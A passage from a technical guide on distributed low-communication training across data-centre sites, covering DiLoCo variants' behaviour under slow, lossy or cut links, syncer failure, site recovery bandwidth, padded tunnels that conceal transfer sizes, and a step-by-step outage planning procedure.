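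### Leaving room for exceptional transfers

A tunnel sized closely to the updates has little room for other traffic. The 0.5-gigabit tunnel has about 0.07 gigabits per second left after the updates and headers, but the reference run's logs, checkpoints and training data take an estimated 0.2. Carrying everything would take at least 0.65 gigabits per second, so 0.8 is a more realistic choice.

Large one-time transfers are harder to fit in. Sending a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint through the spare capacity of the 0.5-gigabit tunnel would take about 39 hours, even if nothing else used that capacity. A site that needs a copy of the training state after a long failure would have to wait just as long. The operator could temporarily raise the tunnel's rate, but an observer would see the increase and could use it to estimate the size of the transfer, which might reveal the size of the model.

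The alternative is to always run the tunnel fast enough to carry a checkpoint. Delivering the same checkpoint within an hour while updates continue would take about 3.3 gigabits per second. Nearly 2.9 of that would normally be dummy data, an overhead of more than 700%, but the total would be less than 1% of the traffic on a filled 400-gigabit link. An operator who can't spare that much bandwidth can keep recent checkpoints at every site, so that most recoveries need only a small transfer or none.

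## Planning for slow, lossy and broken links

When a link slows down, drops packets or fails, the effect on training depends on whether the training method makes the sites wait and on how they catch up afterward. Google has tested failing chips extensively, but tests of failing links are rare, so most of the figures below for the reference run are calculations.

### Who waits

Extra network delay does little harm to low-communication methods. Another 100 milliseconds would badly slow data-parallel training, but in the reference run it adds a fraction of a second to each 1,000-second round of DiLoCo. Streaming DiLoCo keeps computing during the delay.

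A loss of bandwidth matters more. If the reference link fell from 400 gigabits per second to 4, sites using 4-bit DiLoCo would wait 100 seconds per round, while Streaming DiLoCo would run as before. If the link fell to 0.2 gigabits per second, half the average traffic, Streaming DiLoCo's chips would be idle about half the time. Decoupled DiLoCo's chips would stay busy, but the syncer would merge each fragment about every 200 steps instead of every 100.

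The next table shows how long the chips would be idle if the link failed completely. It assumes a 400-gigabit link, a five-step overlap for Streaming DiLoCo, and software that waits for the link instead of crashing.

| Method | One-minute outage | One-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | both sites, 1 minute | both sites, 1 hour |
| DiLoCo | usually none, at most 1 minute | both sites, about 52 minutes |
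| Streaming DiLoCo | both sites, up to 10 seconds | both sites, about 59 minutes |
| Asynchronous DiLoCo, server at site A | A none, B usually none | A none, B about 52 minutes |
| Decoupled DiLoCo or gossip | none | none, but the sites train separately |

DiLoCo's sites keep computing until their round ends, on average 500 seconds into the outage. Streaming DiLoCo's sites stop within a minute because a fragment is due at every step. The schedule that smooths its traffic therefore makes it slightly worse at handling a long outage. With either method, the operator could avoid this stall by letting a site skip a missed exchange and continue training on its own.

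### How far the sites drift apart

In the test that comes closest to a failing link, Douillard and colleagues (2023) randomly dropped each site's outer gradient with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. A site that missed an exchange continued training from its own parameters for another round. More frequent drops made training less stable, with temporary spikes in perplexity, but did little lasting damage. When each site had a different kind of text and missed half its exchanges, the final perplexity was 2.1% worse than with perfect communication.

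Random drops also produce some long gaps between successful exchanges. If the test used the settings of the paper's main experiment, 128 rounds of 500 steps, a typical site would have missed about six exchanges in a row at some point. It would then have trained alone for about 3,500 steps, or nearly ten hours at the reference run's pace.

The result doesn't transfer directly to a cut cable, though. The models were small. If eight sites took part, about four still contributed to each exchange, so a site that reconnected received a shared model that had kept improving. When the only link in a two-site run fails, the sites can't merge their models at all.

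In DiLoCo, synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. In the reference run, 1,000 steps take 2.8 hours, and a single outage of that length should do less harm than a gap that long in every round. The sites' outer gradients also pointed in more similar directions after 1,000 steps than after 250. The researchers suspect that longer training averages out some of the noise.

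If a site never comes back, the main loss is its computing power. Douillard and colleagues compared a run that dropped from eight sites to four halfway through with one that grew from four to eight. Both used the same total amount of computing, and the final models were about equally good.

### A cut link in Decoupled DiLoCo

Decoupled DiLoCo's sites never wait for the syncer, so their chips keep working through any outage. Whether merging continues depends on where the syncer runs. If the whole syncer runs at site A, it can continue with a quorum of 1 and merge only A's work, while B trains alone. If each site hosts one shard of the syncer, the shards can't average their outer gradients over the broken link, and merging probably stops at both sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* has the syncer give a weight of zero to a site that fails while its shard keeps running,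 but a cut link makes the shard unreachable too.

Reconnecting after an outage can also give one site's work too much weight or erase it. Suppose site A hosts the syncer and its link to site B fails for an hour, during which both sites complete 360 steps. The syncer weights each site by the work that site has done since it last received the fragment being merged. That is about 100 steps for A but 400 to 500 for B, so B's version would count four to five times as much as A's in the first merges. If B instead receives a backlog of merged fragments first, they overwrite its own version and the run loses B's hour of work. The outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive after the outage, so the operator should test reconnection in advance.

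### Losing the syncer

If the syncer fails, the sites keep training but drift apart, as they do when a link is cut. To resume merging, the run needs the merged model and outer momentum that the syncer held. Google saves these in checkpoints, but its failure simulations don't include losing the syncer.

The checkpoints need coordination because the syncer and the sites run independently. Suppose the syncer saves its state at step 1,000, and a site saves its own after receiving a fragment merged at step 1,001. If the run restarted from those files, the site would have an update that the syncer's state did not include.

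The syncer avoids this by saving its own state first and then sending each site a message with its step count, which triggers the site to save too. The site confirms the save in its next message. The syncer also records messages that were already on their way when it saved, so that it can replay them after a restart. It leaves failed sites out of the checkpoint, and they later get a copy from a healthy site.

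Losing the central server in asynchronous DiLoCo would be worse, because each site would stop at the end of its round, when it needs a new model from the server. Gossip methods avoid this problem because they have no central process.

### Google's failure simulations

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests chip failures on a very large scale by simulating them. Each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, the time between failures is

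$$\frac{1\text{ year}}{1{,}200{,}000} \approx 26\text{ seconds}$$

When a chip fails, its whole slice, the block of chips it belongs to, goes offline and returns after a random delay. Elastic data-parallel training can continue without the slice, but the entire run must first stop for tens of seconds to reorganize. In Decoupled DiLoCo, only the affected site stops. The table shows goodput for three cluster sizes.

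| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 sites | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 sites | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 sites | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Training across eight sites of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, has the same goodput as elastic data-parallel training on 150,000 chips, because a failure at one site interrupts only that site's work.

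A chart in Google's announcement compares Decoupled DiLoCo's 88% with 27% for data-parallel training. Douillard doesn't explain the 27% there, but it matches the result without elasticity. The paper's main comparison uses 58%, which is fairer because Google already has an elastic version of data-parallel training. A run takes about 1.5 times as long at 58% as at 88%, and more than three times as long at 27%.

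The failures barely affected the quality of a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Decoupled DiLoCo's average text score was 69.8 with or without them, and its vision score was 58.6 with them and 58.8 without. After fine-tuning, however, the model trained with failures scored 28.7 on GSM8K, while the one trained without them scored 35.4. Both scored higher than the data-parallel model.

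These simulations model chip failures, not cut links. Their settings are the number of chips, how often they fail, how much their speeds vary, and how long reorganization and repair take. Chips at different sites also fail independently, so with eight sites at least one is nearly always training, whereas a cut link affects both ends at once. An operator with two sites therefore can't use the 88%, or even the 70% for two sites, to predict how a run would cope with an unreliable link.

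There is less evidence from real runs. Google reports how fast its 12-billion-parameter run trained over real links, but not how it handled an outage. Douillard says that in tests with artificial hardware failures, training continued after the loss of entire sites, which later rejoined. Covenant-72B's training also continued as participants joined and left, but an average of 17 contributed to each round, whereas a two-site run that loses its link has no other sites to merge with.

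### Lost packets

Most software sends data over TCP, which resends lost packets, so packet loss only delays the data. The formula given earlier for a padded tunnel's rate under congestion also roughly gives the rate of an ordinary TCP connection. With a 10-millisecond round trip, 1,500-byte packets and one loss event per 10,000 packets, a single connection carries about 150 megabits per second. The reference run's 0.4 gigabits per second would need three connections in parallel, or nine if the link were three times as long.

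The alternative is to continue without some of the lost data. In *DBLP*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that stops resending once enough of a gradient has arrived. They first discarded 40% or 80% of the gradients during parts of an image classifier's training. Doing this in the last two-thirds of training barely changed the model's final accuracy, but doing it in the first third lowered it. Their protocol therefore normally tolerates losing about 41% of a gradient, or 42% for one model, but only 1% to 2% at the start of training and whenever the size of the gradient changes sharply.

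The researchers then tested DBLP on three workers and a server, with injected bursts that destroyed 60% to 90% of packets. A version with a fixed low tolerance took roughly four to six times as long to complete the affected exchanges. DBLP's final accuracy was at most 1.55 percentage points lower.

The paper also attributes a nine-point increase in the rival version's extra training time to two short bursts in 930 exchanges. By its own figures, those bursts would add only about 1% to sending time, so most of the increase is probably ordinary variation between runs.

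These results are weak evidence about DiLoCo over long distances, because the models had at most 125 million parameters and exchanged gradients at every step. The sensitivity early in training is still relevant, and the dropped-update test probably couldn't have detected it, since the paper's runs normally began after 24,000 ordinary steps. An operator with an unreliable link could reduce the risk by doing the first part of training at one site.

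Operators of low-communication training have little reason to accept lost data. If 1% of packets are lost, resending them takes only 4 megabits per second in the reference run. A lost packet could also do more harm than in data-parallel training, because at four bits per value it carries 100 steps' worth of changes to nearly 2,900 parameters. If only one site fails to receive a packet, the sites' copies of those parameters may stay slightly different from then on.

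Multicast rules out TCP, so Shah and Blier had to plan for packet loss. If a packet is lost before it reaches the chip that adds up a site's incoming updates, the sum is missing one site's contribution to a few values, which they argue most training methods can tolerate. The packets the chip sends out contain every site's contribution, so it keeps a copy of each and resends it on request. If one site's data is late, the chip eventually sends a partial sum.

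The researchers' employer backs a network that would use this design, and they describe their paper as "primarily theoretical". It contains no measurements of packet loss, and its model leaves out outages and varying delays.

### Bringing a site back

In Decoupled DiLoCo, a site that misses a few merges can catch up through the normal schedule. After a long failure it needs a recent copy of the parameters and of AdamW's running averages. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes the process:

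1. The returning site connects to the syncer and waits for a merged fragment, which arrives with the syncer's current step count.
2. It sends that step count to a healthy site and asks for a copy.
3. The healthy site keeps training. Once it has received the same step count from the syncer, it sends its parameters and AdamW averages in the background.
4. The returning site stores any merged fragments that arrive during the transfer.
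5. When the copy is complete, it applies the stored fragments and starts training.

Because the healthy site waits for the matching step count, its copy and the stored fragments together include every update.

The transfer may take at most $H$ syncer steps. If it takes longer, the other sites wait, so that the returning site's state is never more out of date than another site's could be. To avoid a wait, the link needs spare capacity of

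$$B_{\text{recovery}} = \frac{3N \times 32}{H\,t_c}$$

bits per second, because the copy, like a checkpoint, takes up 12 bytes per parameter. For the reference run, this comes to 9.6 gigabits per second, 24 times the average rate of the 4-bit updates. The table shows how long the 1.2-terabyte copy would take if it had the whole link to itself.

| Link speed | Time to copy | Time the other site waits |
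|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gbps | 5.3 hours | about 5 hours |
| 5 Gbps | 32 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 400 Gbps | 24 seconds | none |

With two sites and a slow link, the time limit could do more harm than good. At 0.5 gigabits per second, the healthy site would sit idle for five hours so that the other could rejoin. Relaxing the limit would let the healthy site keep working, but the returning site would start from an older state than Google's design permits.

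Elastic data-parallel training has to pause for the whole transfer every time a site or slice joins. When Google tested borrowing idle chips for part of a run, adding 25% more computing power made data-parallel training take 7% longer. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the same addition cut training time by 10%.

A site may be able to avoid most of the transfer by saving its own checkpoints. After a crash, it could reload the AdamW averages from local storage. If its syncer shard kept running and holds the full merged model, the site could get the parameters from that shard. The averages would be out of date, but Douillard and colleagues found that sharing them between sites brought no significant improvement and tripled the traffic. This suggests that each site can train with its own averages, though they didn't test averages that were hours old.

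The parameters alone take up 400 gigabytes at 32 bits each. If nothing else had to be sent, a 5-gigabit-per-second link could carry them in 11 minutes, which is within the time limit.

### Recovery through a padded tunnel

Sending the copy through the 0.5-gigabit tunnel alongside normal updates would take about 39 hours. Delivering it within the time limit would require 10.5 gigabits per second, and an observer would notice the higher rate.

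The operator has several ways to handle this:

| Tunnel rate | Average rate | Time to deliver the copy | Visible to an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 Gbps | 0.5 Gbps | 39 hours | no change |
| raised to 10.5 Gbps when a site needs a copy | about 0.5 Gbps | 17 minutes | the recovery and its approximate size |
| raised to 10.5 Gbps for one hour every day | 0.9 Gbps | 17 minutes, after a wait of up to a day | a daily schedule |
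| always 10.5 Gbps | 10.5 Gbps | 17 minutes | no change |

Raising the rate at the same time every day hides whether a site needed a copy, as long as the operator fills the unused time with dummy data. This schedule works best if sites can usually restart from their own checkpoints and only occasionally need a full copy. Running at 10.5 gigabits per second all the time is simpler and would use less than 3% of the 400-gigabit link.

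### A planning procedure

1. Decide how long the sites may train apart. For the reference run, 1,000 steps, or 2.8 hours, is a reasonable first limit, because DiLoCo lost little quality at that interval in small models. Decide in advance whether to merge the sites' work after a longer outage or keep only one site's version.
2. Choose where the syncer runs. Hosting all of it at one site lets that site keep merging during a cut, but takes more bandwidth in normal use than one shard per site. In either case, keep a recent copy of the merged model and outer momentum at a second site.
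3. Save checkpoints at every site, at least as often as the chosen outage limit, and confirm that a site can restart from its own files.
4. Reserve capacity for a full recovery using the formula above. If the link can't supply it, decide whether the healthy site should wait or continue. If the traffic is padded, settle the tunnel's rate before the run starts.
5. Rehearse a disconnection on a trial run. Block the link for a minute, an hour and longer than the limit, both early and late in training. After each reconnection, check how much weight each site gets in the first merges, how long the loss takes to recover, and whether the tunnel's outside rate changes. Google's software can replay a recorded or invented sequence of failures exactly, and a similar tool would let the operator compare settings under the same outage.
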